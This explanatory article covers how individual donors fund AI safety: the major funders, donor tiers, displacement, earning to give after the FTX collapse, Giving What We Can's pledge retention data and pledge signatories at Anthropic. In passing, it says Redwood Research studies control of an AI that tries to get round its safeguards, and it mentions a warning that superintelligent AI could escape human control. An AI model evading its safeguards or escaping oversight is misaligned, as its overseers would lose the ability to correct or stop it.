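# Individual donors, earning to give and small-dollar funding of AI safety

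## Who pays for AI safety work and what kinds of donor there are

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. AI companies and governments each pay for part of this work. Philanthropy pays for much of the work done outside companies and governments, such as independent research institutes, policy groups, courses and public campaigns. The biggest gifts come from a handful of foundations and grantmakers backed by very rich people. Individual donors also contribute. They are people who give from their own income or wealth and are not billionaires, such as a software engineer who sends $50 a month or an early employee of an AI company with a few million dollars in shares to give away.

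Some individual donors take or keep a well-paid job so they can donate much of their pay, a practice called earning to give. It comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many of AI safety's early funders and staff also came from EA.

### What the money pays for

The most familiar use of the money is research. The nonprofit Redwood Research develops ways to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get round its safeguards. Donors also fund evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, Percy Liang at Stanford created Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers run on new models before release. Policy money goes to think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which have studied chips that could enforce limits on their own use and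 ways to stop thieves from copying a trained model. Training programmes bring people into the field. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact had taught more than 4,500 people in online courses by October 2025.

All these examples come from *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a post meant to attract other funders by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, which was then called Open Philanthropy. It picked its own successes, so the list is a fair guide to the kinds of work but a poor guide to how often such grants succeed. Advocacy belongs on the list too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, has moved from technical research towards persuading the public and policymakers.

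Most of the cost of AI safety work is staff. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society might get through the arrival of superintelligent AI, budgeted $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time posts in 2026, or about $317,000 each. Its larger plan, $5.1 million for 16.02 posts, has almost the same average cost, so an additional post costs roughly as much as the others. The average is far more than a researcher takes home because it covers all staff, including managers and fundraisers, as well as events and overheads.

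Pay itself is lower, at least at some groups. Lucido Data's *The EleutherAI Institute* lists salaries from the 2024 tax filing of that nonprofit, which studies the inner workings of AI models: $104,000 for a researcher, $111,000 for a senior researcher and $165,000 for the lead researcher. The two organisations surely pay differently, so overhead doesn't explain the whole gap between these figures and Forethought's. Still, $300,000 a year is a usable round number for what a donor would have to give to fund one more person at an established research nonprofit.

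Some projects need much less money. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams on research or policy projects, asked for $126,000 to run one edition at a basic level, or $180,000 to also plan further ahead and look for another organiser. Its appeal, *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*, is on Manifund, a website where people post projects and anyone can donate. BlueDot Impact's "rapid grants" for projects, events and travel are smaller still. BlueDot had made 1,181 of them by 1 November 2026, for a total of about $3.5 million, or just under $3,000 each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). BlueDot's grants to people switching careers into the field averaged about $59,000.

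### The large funders, and why one of them matters so much

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It spends mainly the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Coefficient's staff find and vet the grants. Manifund counts $409 million in Coefficient's public grant lists for 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. Its 2026 estimates for other funders are $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI; $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors; up to $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit; about $100 million for the Astralis Foundation, which pools the money of more than a dozen donors;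 $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds and Moskovitz joined this year; $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; and $20 million for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The Longview figure is based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by the start of November.

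AI safety came to depend on Coefficient Giving gradually. Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, when few others did, and it built a staff who could judge projects in an obscure subject. New groups applied there, and those that did well got renewals and bigger budgets. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient recruiting post from May, still describes scaling up the best past grantees as a special focus, along with recruiting founders and helping them start new groups. After some years of such growth, a nonprofit can have a payroll that no other donor could cover.

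Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that the real test of over-concentration is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, and he thinks that often nobody could. He recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Lewars runs an advisory firm for major donors and a small fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly, but the facts he starts from are not really in dispute. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post from December 2024, put one donor's share at "often 80%" among groups that Good Ventures is willing to fund. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source.

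Some organisations have attracted several large funders. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters. But all three belong to the same small group of large funders. According to the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. At least one new donor has appeared since then, the German technology investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years.

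### Individual donors by size

How much a person gives decides which doors are open, because funders and advisers set minimums.

People who give less than $1,000 a year usually do so through a donation page. Forethought, for example, takes card payments and bank transfers through Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that promotes giving and runs a donation platform, with tax relief in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. On Manifund, donors can fund a single project or give to a regrantor, who grants other people's money using their own judgement. Pooled funds, in which a manager picks the grants, have become scarcer. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the standard choice, closed in August 2026, and Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund and welcomes donations, but Manifund could find no public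 record of its grants by 1 November.

Most people who give a tenth of a professional salary fall between $1,000 and $50,000. They use the same routes as smaller donors, but one person's gift can fund a whole small project. In a $1 million round that grantmaking.ai ran in 2026 with money from the donor Anton Makiievskyi, the average grant was $30,303. Many gifts of this size come as shares or from a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a charity that takes a deductible gift now and pays it out later on the donor's advice. Forethought accepts both. Together, modest gifts can fund a sizeable organisation for a while. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from small donors in a drive that began in December 2025, plus $1.6 million in matching money from SFF, against a goal of $6 million. Moskovitz later gave MIRI $10 million.

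A donor with $50,000 to give can join the grantmaking systems that larger funders use. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, has evaluators who assess applications and advise its funders on what to give. New funders need only a reasonable chance of distributing $50,000 in the coming round, and Lightcone Commons charges 5% on top of the grants. Its tentative first list of funders included Andreas Stuhlmüller at about $100,000, Timothy Telleen-Lawton at about $200,000 and Tallinn at $10 million. Longview's private funds have a $100,000 minimum. Towards the top of this band, one person's yearly giving comes close to the cost of a research post.

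Funders seek out donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient Giving offers them a custom portfolio of grants, introductions to experts and chances to fund jointly with Good Ventures. In October 2025 it was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. Longview's advisory service starts at $1 million a year, and Macroscopic may advise people who want to give more than that.

This top band may soon grow, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in late 2026. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, but many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The Astralis Foundation will not be able to receive their donations, because it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

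### Three kinds of recipient in the United States

Most of the routes above send money to 501(c)(3) charities, nonprofits that can receive tax-deductible gifts but may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without the limits placed on charities and do some election work, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Political committees exist to spend money on elections. A PAC gives limited sums to candidates, while a super PAC can spend unlimited sums but must do so independently of them.

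### Marginal value, room for more funding and displacement

Suppose a nonprofit has $3 million, which pays ten researchers $300,000 each, and has found one good candidate for an eleventh post. The next dollar it receives goes towards the eleventh salary, and the good that dollar does is its marginal value. This may be well below the average value per dollar of the $3 million if the nonprofit hired its best people first. A donor deciding where to give needs the marginal value, since the first ten salaries are already covered. The nonprofit's room for more funding, meaning how much more it could use well in a given period, is $300,000. Anything beyond that would sit in the bank or pay for a weaker hire.

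GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works closely with Good Ventures, uses the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Each is willing to fill the gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she has a reason to give nothing towards it and support something else. Bob has the same reason if he learns that Alice will pay, so each gains by keeping quiet and waiting for the other to give.

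Suppose Bob is a large funder that waits until December and then tops the nonprofit up to its target. If Alice gives $10,000 in June, Bob gives $290,000 instead of $300,000. The nonprofit hires the eleventh researcher either way, and Bob has $10,000 more for whatever is next on his list. This is called displacement, or "funging" in donors' slang, from "fungible". If Bob had instead fixed his grant at $200,000 in January, Alice's gift would have raised the nonprofit's budget by the full $10,000.

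Donors have less reason to give if they expect their gifts to displace a large funder's grants, a worry recorded in Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes on a conversation with the economist S. Nageeb Ali. To address this problem, GiveWell and Good Ventures finalised and announced Good Ventures' grants before the giving season at the end of the year. GiveWell acknowledged that a gift this year might still reduce the large grant next year, but thought the link was too weak to matter much. Another remedy is for the large funder to cover only a fixed percentage of each funding gap. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) describes how this can still cause partial displacement when the unfilled part carries over to the next year.

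Real funding gaps are harder to interpret than Alice's. Under the May recruiting post, a commenter named five AI safety groups that he thought could usefully absorb another $10 million and asked why Coefficient Giving had not funded them. The reply from Coefficient's side was that a group may be looking for other donors on purpose, or may have good uses for the money that still fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin". It may also have found those uses only after its last grant, or be waiting for the funder's staff to have time to look. A small donor usually cannot tell which of these applies.

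## Earning to give as a career choice

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers that do good, and earning to give became its best-known idea. The practice is much older. Friedrich Engels worked for years at a textile business job he hated so that he could support Karl Marx. *History of "Earning to Give"* (Kaufman, 2012) traces the modern argument to Brian Tomasik's 2006 essay *Why activists should consider making lots of money*. MacAskill developed that argument into a philosophical case.

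### Why a donor might do more good than an employee

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a charity doctor in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 on average, give away two-thirds and keep the same $50,000. Her donations can pay for a doctor to do the work she turned down and for a second doctor. She can also fund the best charity she knows of, but she can only work for one that offers her a job. If she changes her mind about which cause matters most, she can redirect her donations far more easily than she could change profession.

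MacAskill also argues that a donor is harder to replace than an employee. Charity jobs attract many good applicants. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor and the next applicant would save nine, she saves one extra life a week by taking the job. Someone else would take the well-paid job if she didn't, but that person would probably give little away, so nearly all of her donations are additional. In *Which field of law should you go into?* (2013), he illustrated the point more simply for law students, saying that you do no good by pushing aside a trained bystander who is already giving a heart attack victim CPR and taking over.

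MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that her donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, which gives a ratio of 20. He then doubled it, on the assumption that half of the good she would have done in the charity job would have happened without her. He called these numbers conservative, but most of the 40 comes from the factor of ten. That factor doesn't apply to someone choosing between working for an AI safety nonprofit and funding that same nonprofit, so the ratio falls to 4.

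### The sum for an AI safety donor

A software engineer who earns $400,000 and gives away 25% of it donates $100,000 a year. That pays for half of a $200,000 post at an AI safety nonprofit, or less than a third of one at Forethought's average of about $317,000. Under MacAskill's method, funding half a worker when half of her own work is replaceable gives a ratio of exactly 1. Sophie came out well ahead because charity doctors earn so much less than she could and because she gave away two-thirds of her pay. AI safety nonprofits pay far better than most charities, so each donated dollar buys less labour.

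Whether donating does more good than taking the post depends heavily on the guess that half of her work is replaceable. Suppose the engineer would do 100 units of good a year in the post, the runner-up would do 80, and the nonprofit has other applicants about as good as the runner-up whom it can't afford to hire. If she takes the post, she adds 20 units. If she keeps her job and donates, she funds half of another post, which adds 40. Donating does more good as long as the other applicants are more than two-thirds as good as she is. If she gave 50% of her pay, or her employer matched her gifts one for one, she would fund a whole post and that threshold would fall to half.

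Now suppose the nonprofit has the money for the post but can't find anyone else worth hiring. It would spend the $200,000 on something less valuable, worth, say, 20 units. The engineer would then add 80 units by taking the post but only 10 by donating $100,000. So even at the same salary, whether she should donate or apply for the job depends on whether the field is short of money or people.

*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, 2015) defines a cause as short of a type of talent when one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to that person's salary. *Earning to give*, also from 80,000 Hours, suggests asking a nonprofit whether it would rather hire you or receive what you could donate. A hiring manager's answer is more informative than any of the made-up units above, but people early in their careers can rarely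 get one because nobody yet knows how good they will be.

Critics attacked the replaceability step early on. In his *Earning to Give Transcript*, Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer and long-time donor, recalls that early effective altruists dismissed many useful careers as "fully replaceable" because they thought the number of nonprofit workers depended only on the money available. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* objects instead that people able to earn around $500,000 a year, as only about 1% of Americans do, have skills they could use elsewhere, unless they have an unusual gift for finance. One of them might do more good than two or three average nonprofit workers. Also, if someone takes a nonprofit post and the runner-up finds a similar job at another nonprofit, the field gains almost a whole extra worker.

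### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

When 80,000 Hours started, money was the obvious problem, and the organisation led its publicity with earning to give. In its *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a co-founder recalls that salaries there were about £15,000, so an extra $100,000 would have paid for four people.

By July 2015, 80,000 Hours was trying to undo the impression it had given of earning to give. It asked four of its staff what share of altruistic graduates who were open to any career should aim to earn to give for the long term, and their answers ranged from 10% to 20% (80,000 Hours, 2015). MacAskill wrote that he regretted how he had presented the idea, because he hadn't realised how much more memorable it would be than the rest of the advice. The staff favoured a low share because organisations in the movement reported more trouble finding people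 than money, some donors could already pay several salaries each, and Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years.

Hurford disagreed in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, suggesting that closer to 50% of people, and perhaps as many as 80%, should earn to give. This was partly because a few staff at a good organisation can put a lot of donated money to use. Both sides' figures were rough guesses, and the four answers from 80,000 Hours were a straw poll.

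AI safety was one of the main examples in the talent-gaps article that followed in November. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it judged enough for the remaining good proposals. Two academic centres had raised large grants but might not have been able to fill their posts. 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries wouldn't help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. Higher pay also can't easily make people care about the risks, and it is hard for a funder to tell from day to day whether a computer scientist who doesn't care is doing useful research.

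That was a reasonable assessment of a tiny field, but it described the field at one point in time. In 2019 the organisation added a warning to the article, saying that the term "talent gaps" had confused people and that it was better to name the particular skills a problem needed. Fellowships now produce many junior researchers, but people who can supervise them or run an organisation are still hard to find. The calculation above should therefore give different answers for an engineer who could manage a research team and one who would be an average junior researcher.

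### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn to give. MacAskill suggested the idea to him when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He went into finance and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, saying he would give away the vast majority of his profits. In March 2022 Wikipedia's *Earning to give* listed him as a prominent example and as the richest person in the world under 30, and 80,000 Hours featured him on its page about the practice. According to King's Business School's *Wealth or work?*, his fortune peaked at around $26 billion early that year.

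In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the FTX Future Fund, which made AI one of its main areas and quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. When FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, the fund's staff had just resigned and warned that the fund would probably never pay many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees had already planned work and hired people based on those promises. Others had received their money but didn't know whether they could keep it, because the bankrupt company tried to recover charitable gifts as well as investments and political donations. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it instead.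 A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Critics had worried for years that earning to give could corrupt donors. In 2013 the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks warned that someone who takes a job in finance only to give the money away may slowly become a different person. MacAskill had considered the same danger in his paper and suggested that donors declare their intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing. Bankman-Fried had done so. A public promise discourages a donor from keeping the money, but it doesn't stop him from stealing it, and having promised billions to good causes may make the theft easier for him to excuse.

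MacAskill's paper also defended what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often ethically better to earn to give in a morally controversial job than in a harmless one that pays less. In one of his examples, an engineer considers a job at a petrochemical company. If she refuses it, someone else will take it and produce the same carbon dioxide, so her taking the job leaves nobody worse off and the people her donations help better off. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, which are mostly illegal, so the Strong Claim never covered fraud. 80,000 Hours is now much stricter. It recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good for society, and says that doing harm "for the greater good" is almost never a good idea. It had already published a long analysis of harmful jobs in June 2017, more than five years before FTX failed.

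The collapse of FTX changed how 80,000 Hours views people who set out to become extremely rich in order to give. It says that it felt ashamed of having promoted Bankman-Fried and is unsure how far to recommend this more ambitious kind of earning to give. It advises people who pursue it to choose advisers willing to challenge them, set up proper corporate governance and share decisions about the money. It sees much less danger for accountants, engineers and doctors who give from a salary. That distinction seems right, because an engineer who gives $100,000 a year has little opportunity to do what Bankman-Fried did, and if she stops giving, a nonprofit loses half a salary, which it can usually survive.

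### The advice in 2025 and 2026

After the collapse, Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that the AI safety community had grown rapidly since ChatGPT but its funding had not kept pace, and that Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work. He thought giving was especially valuable at that time because new donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

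In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on careers that help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but earning to give did not return to the top of its list. In April 2026, its menu of career reviews had nine AI-focused paths, including research, policy and grantmaking for AI safety, and listed earning to give under "Other top paths". On its earning to give page, 80,000 Hours still says that this path is not typically the best way to have an impact, but is worth considering for people who are well suited to a high-paying job, already have one they like, or see no good direct-work job open to them. It suggests that they make a public commitment, such as the 10% Pledge, to keep their goals from fading.

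Funding for AI safety may now be growing faster than the field can use it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, says the organization's staff also advise dozens of other funders, some with billions to give. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) expected much more funding soon, largely from Anthropic's founders and early employees. *We need unhobbled donors*, however, argues that this money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that individuals who can give quickly should start neglected projects before it does.

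Manifund's experience gives that argument some support. In 2026 Manifund was raising money from people who earn to give $50,000 or more a year, even though it thought good opportunities would be scarce once AI company employees began to donate. In August 2023 four of its regrantors had given $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with another, Resolution. The merged group won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The engineer in the example could have covered the $143,000 with about a year and a half of donations. The case shows that a modest sum can help start a group that a large funder later supports. But Manifund picked it as its best result, and the later grant shows that a big funder was impressed, which is weaker evidence than a research result.

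This favours people who already earn well over people who are still choosing a career. Someone earning $400,000 can give this year, while a student who goes into finance now may need most of a decade to reach that salary. By then the Anthropic money should have arrived, and people who can run projects may be much more valuable. Some people can also combine direct work with donating. A comment under *Why and how to earn to give* points out that some direct jobs, especially in AI safety, pay so well that people in them can easily give away tens of thousands of dollars a year.

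### When the best-paid job is at an AI company

For many engineers, the highest offer comes from a company building the most advanced AI systems, which are the systems that AI safety donors worry about. The current version of Tomasik's essay includes the objection that, at companies that help speed up AI, the effects of the work itself may cancel out much of the good done by the donations.

The usual reply is again that the engineer is replaceable. If she refuses the job, someone else will take it, give nothing to safety and perhaps care less about the risks. Suppose she does $400,000 worth of work a year and her replacement would do 90% as much. She then adds $40,000 worth of work to the company and gives $100,000 to safety. If the replacement would do only half as much, she adds $200,000 worth, and to offset the harm, each dollar she gives has to do twice as much good as a dollar of the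 company's work does harm. Pay is a poor measure of how much a person speeds up AI, so the exact figures are unreliable. But AI companies pay so much because good engineers are scarce and therefore hard to replace, so the reply is weakest for the people with the largest salaries.

Another reply is that these companies also employ people to make their systems safer, and an engineer on such a team may do good even before she donates. That depends on whether the safety work reduces the danger or mainly helps the company sell its products, and people who worry about AI disagree about this. The rule against harmful jobs doesn't settle the dispute, because they also disagree about whether working at Anthropic or OpenAI is harmful. Those who think it is can choose other well-paid work, such as quantitative trading, but would lose benefits such as Anthropic's matching of some employees' share donations.

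An employee who plans to donate company stock can give more if the company grows quickly and less if it slows down for safety, and this may bias her judgement about which is better for the world. Anthropic's leaders seem to have had a similar worry about recruits. In August 2026, before Anthropic went public, Fortune (2026) repeated an Axios report that the company's interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

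## Giving What We Can and other pledge communities

80,000 Hours advises people to commit publicly if they earn to give. The best-known way to do this is the 10% Pledge, which Giving What We Can runs. MacAskill and Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher, founded the organisation in 2009. Its records are some of the best evidence on whether people who promise to give keep doing so.

### What members promise

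People who take Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge promise to give away at least a tenth of their income until they retire. According to the organisation's *The 🔸10% Pledge*, the money should go wherever they sincerely think it will do the most to help others. Members choose the charities themselves and may ignore the organisation's recommendations. Giving What We Can has suggested that students and others without a significant income give 1% of their spending money.

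The pledge is not legally binding, and members can resign. Each member gets an online dashboard that shows gifts made through Giving What We Can's platform and lets them enter gifts made elsewhere. The organisation also sends out a yearly survey, but reporting is optional. Compliance depends mostly on conscience and a public list of members. Giving What We Can can remove names from that list, and it removed Sam Bankman-Fried, member number 1,888, after his fraud conviction, according to the news site Infobae (2026).

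People who aren't ready for a lifetime promise can take the Trial Pledge, which lets them pick a percentage (at least 1%) and a period between six months and five years. Members who take the Further Pledge set an allowance to live on and give away all income above it. Only 22 people had taken this pledge by August 2026. Companies can pledge 10% of their profits.

Since January 2024, members have also been able to pledge a share of their wealth, with 2.5% a year suggested. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, proposed the option and was among the first to take it, according to Giving What We Can's *Head of TED Chris Anderson Signs New “Wealth Pledge”* (2024). He promised to give 10% of his income or 2.5% of his wealth each year, whichever is greater. The reasoning was that income is only a small fraction of what very rich people have.

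Billionaires have their own version, the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Nobody monitors this pledge either, and Buffett called it more of a "moral promise", according to *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Sign-ups have slowed. *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026), in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, cites a CNN count of 96 signatories in the first two years and four in 2026. Unlike a promise to give a tenth of each year's income, the Giving Pledge sets no yearly amount, so a signatory can give nothing for decades without breaking it.

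### From 23 members to more than 11,000

The first 23 people signed Giving What We Can's pledge in November 2009. The organisation reached 300 members in January 2013 and had more than 7,000 by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. It had nearly 10,000 in late 2024. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* showed 11,028 lifetime members in June 2026, plus 1,533 people on a current Trial Pledge. By mid-August the 10% Pledge had 11,153 signatories.

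Press reports after Anthropic's listing in November disagree about how many members Giving What We Can has. Infobae gives almost 11,500, while the Turkish newspaper Takvim, in *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), gives about 12,000. Infobae's figure is probably closer, because about 65 new members joined each month from June to August, and at that pace the total would have been around 11,400 by the end of November. Giving What We Can was advertising 12,000 as its target in August.

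About 1,200 people a year signed the pledge between 2020 and 2022, but only 600 did in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. The number rose to 900 in 2024 and about 1,100 in 2025. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of 1,500 for 2026 and repeats the long-term goal of a million pledgers giving $3 billion a year, which the organisation hopes to reach by 2040. Membership would have to grow by more than 35% a year to reach that goal, compared with about 11% in 2025.

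The most important change for AI safety came in 2014, when Giving What We Can broadened its pledge from fighting extreme poverty in developing countries to improving the lives of others. A gift to an AI research group wouldn't have counted toward the original pledge, but members could now count donations to animal welfare or work on catastrophic risks. The vast majority of members' donations that year still went to global health.

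### How many members keep giving

In March 2022 the University of Oxford announced that Giving What We Can members had pledged $2.5 billion, or about $350,000 each, and given more than $250 million. Giving What We Can (2024) predicted that its nearly 10,000 members would give over $1 billion, a little more than $100,000 each. A 2025 evaluation found about the same average and explained why it was so low.

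Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, looked at people who had pledged between 2013 and 2023 and worked out what share of them recorded any donation in each year after signing. In the first year 59% did. The share then fell quickly and levelled off, and he fitted this curve to it:

P(t) = c + (y₀ − c) × (1 − r)^t

Here P(t) is the share of members who record a gift t years after signing, y₀ is the first-year share (59.4%), c is the floor that the share declines toward (27.8%), and r is the fraction of the remaining gap to the floor that closes each year (48%). The share falls to 44% in the second year, 36% in the third and 29% after five years.

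Members who recorded donations gave an average of $8,491 a year, and that average stayed fairly steady. New members are about 30 on average, so Whitfield assumed 35 years of giving before retirement. Because so many people stop recording donations, those 35 years add up to only about ten years' worth, or $88,000. Surveys suggested that members give somewhat more than they record, so he raised the total by 14%, to $100,000.

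He then asked how much of this money Giving What We Can could take credit for. Discounting future gifts by 3.5% a year left $61,000, of which about 77%, or $47,000, goes to charities he classed as highly effective. Members' survey answers implied that about a third of their giving wouldn't have happened without the organisation, which leaves roughly $15,000 per pledge.

Giving What We Can uses estimates like these to calculate how many dollars it causes people to give for each dollar it spends. The figure was $30 for 2020–2022 and $6 for 2023–2024, and it fell because of slower growth, higher costs and a stricter method. If every assumption is set to its pessimistic value, the later figure falls to $0.90, and its funders would have done better to give directly to the charities. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates $7 for 2025, from $16 million in extra donations at a cost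 of $2.3 million. These figures are averages, and an extra dollar of spending would probably bring in less.

Total donations by members and other donors are larger, because they include gifts that people would have made anyway. They had reached $568 million by June 2026, of which $370 million came through the 10% Pledge and the Trial Pledge. The community now records about $80 million in donations a year.

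The main weakness in this evidence is that roughly 70% of members have no recorded giving. They may be donating without reporting it. Whitfield surveyed some of them and found no meaningful sign that most were donating, though the sample was very small. In its 2026 strategy, the organisation said it had weak evidence that a large proportion of these members were falling short of the pledge, and even weaker, anecdotal evidence that many were giving without recording it. The other 30% are not necessarily keeping the pledge either, because a single small gift is enough to be counted in that group.

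Self-reporting can also inflate the totals. If a member entered a monthly gift and later cancelled it at the bank, the database kept counting it until the member removed the entry. Whitfield's preliminary check suggested that fixing this could cut the estimate of recorded lifetime giving by 20% or more. The organisation now asks members to confirm recurring gifts every year. Another limitation is that the 35-year projection is based on about ten years of data.

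For 2025, Giving What We Can found that members drop out even faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stay give more over time, so the $100,000 average barely changed. People who complete a Trial Pledge before taking the 10% Pledge are much more likely to stay than other members. The trial may strengthen the habit of giving, or just filter out people who would have dropped out anyway.

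### AI safety's share

Whitfield sorted donations into five causes: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, global catastrophic risk, climate change, and building the movement for effective giving. AI safety falls under catastrophic risk, together with pandemics and nuclear war, so one cannot tell from these categories how much it receives. He classified the largest recipients by hand and took a fairly small random sample of the rest. He also left out gifts to donor-advised funds and assumed that they would be divided among causes in the same way, which is a strong assumption if much of that money comes from AI company employees. Ten percentage points of the total would be worth about $8 million a year.

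Members' donations to global health are easier to trace than their donations to AI safety. The University of Oxford's 2022 announcement listed $8.6 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, $4.8 million to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, $3.7 million to two deworming programmes, and another $14.7 million to two global health funds. It listed no AI safety group, although it favoured charities whose results are easy to count.

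More recently, the organisation said in its 2026 strategy that its community's gifts to the global health charities and funds GiveWell recommends prevent a child's death every three hours, or about 2,900 deaths a year. The pledge page suggests a cost of around $4,800 per life saved, so those gifts would come to about $14 million a year, less than a fifth of the $80 million. Total giving to global health must be higher, since some recommended programmes do things other than save lives and donors also support health charities that GiveWell doesn't recommend. Even so, the remaining $66 million could include a substantial sum for AI safety, though the actual amount is unknown.

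Giving What We Can's recommendations matter because half of pledge donations in 2023–2024 went to programmes on its recommended list. Its global health fund passes everything to a GiveWell fund, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. For catastrophic risks, it relied on Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It had last examined both in 2023 and planned to re-examine them, according to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. One of these funds has now closed and the other is closing. Members who care about malaria still have a fund to give to, but those who want someone else to choose their AI safety grants have lost the two obvious options. They can still use the platform to give directly to single groups such as Forethought.

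### Anthropic's signatories

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can in 2010, while a student. Two of his co-founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed the pledge. So have Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide how Claude behaves, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, and Jacob Coxon, who has since quit and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control.

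The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who had signed the pledge, according to Infobae and Takvim. The Greek site Madata, in *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* (2026), describes the same 50 as including investors. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The two lists surely overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Early in 2026 the AI newsletter Transformer, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, guessed that dozens and perhaps hundreds of employees had signed besides the best-known names. Signing doesn't mean the money will go to AI safety. Amodei once described giving $10,000 to VillageReach, which works on vaccine access.

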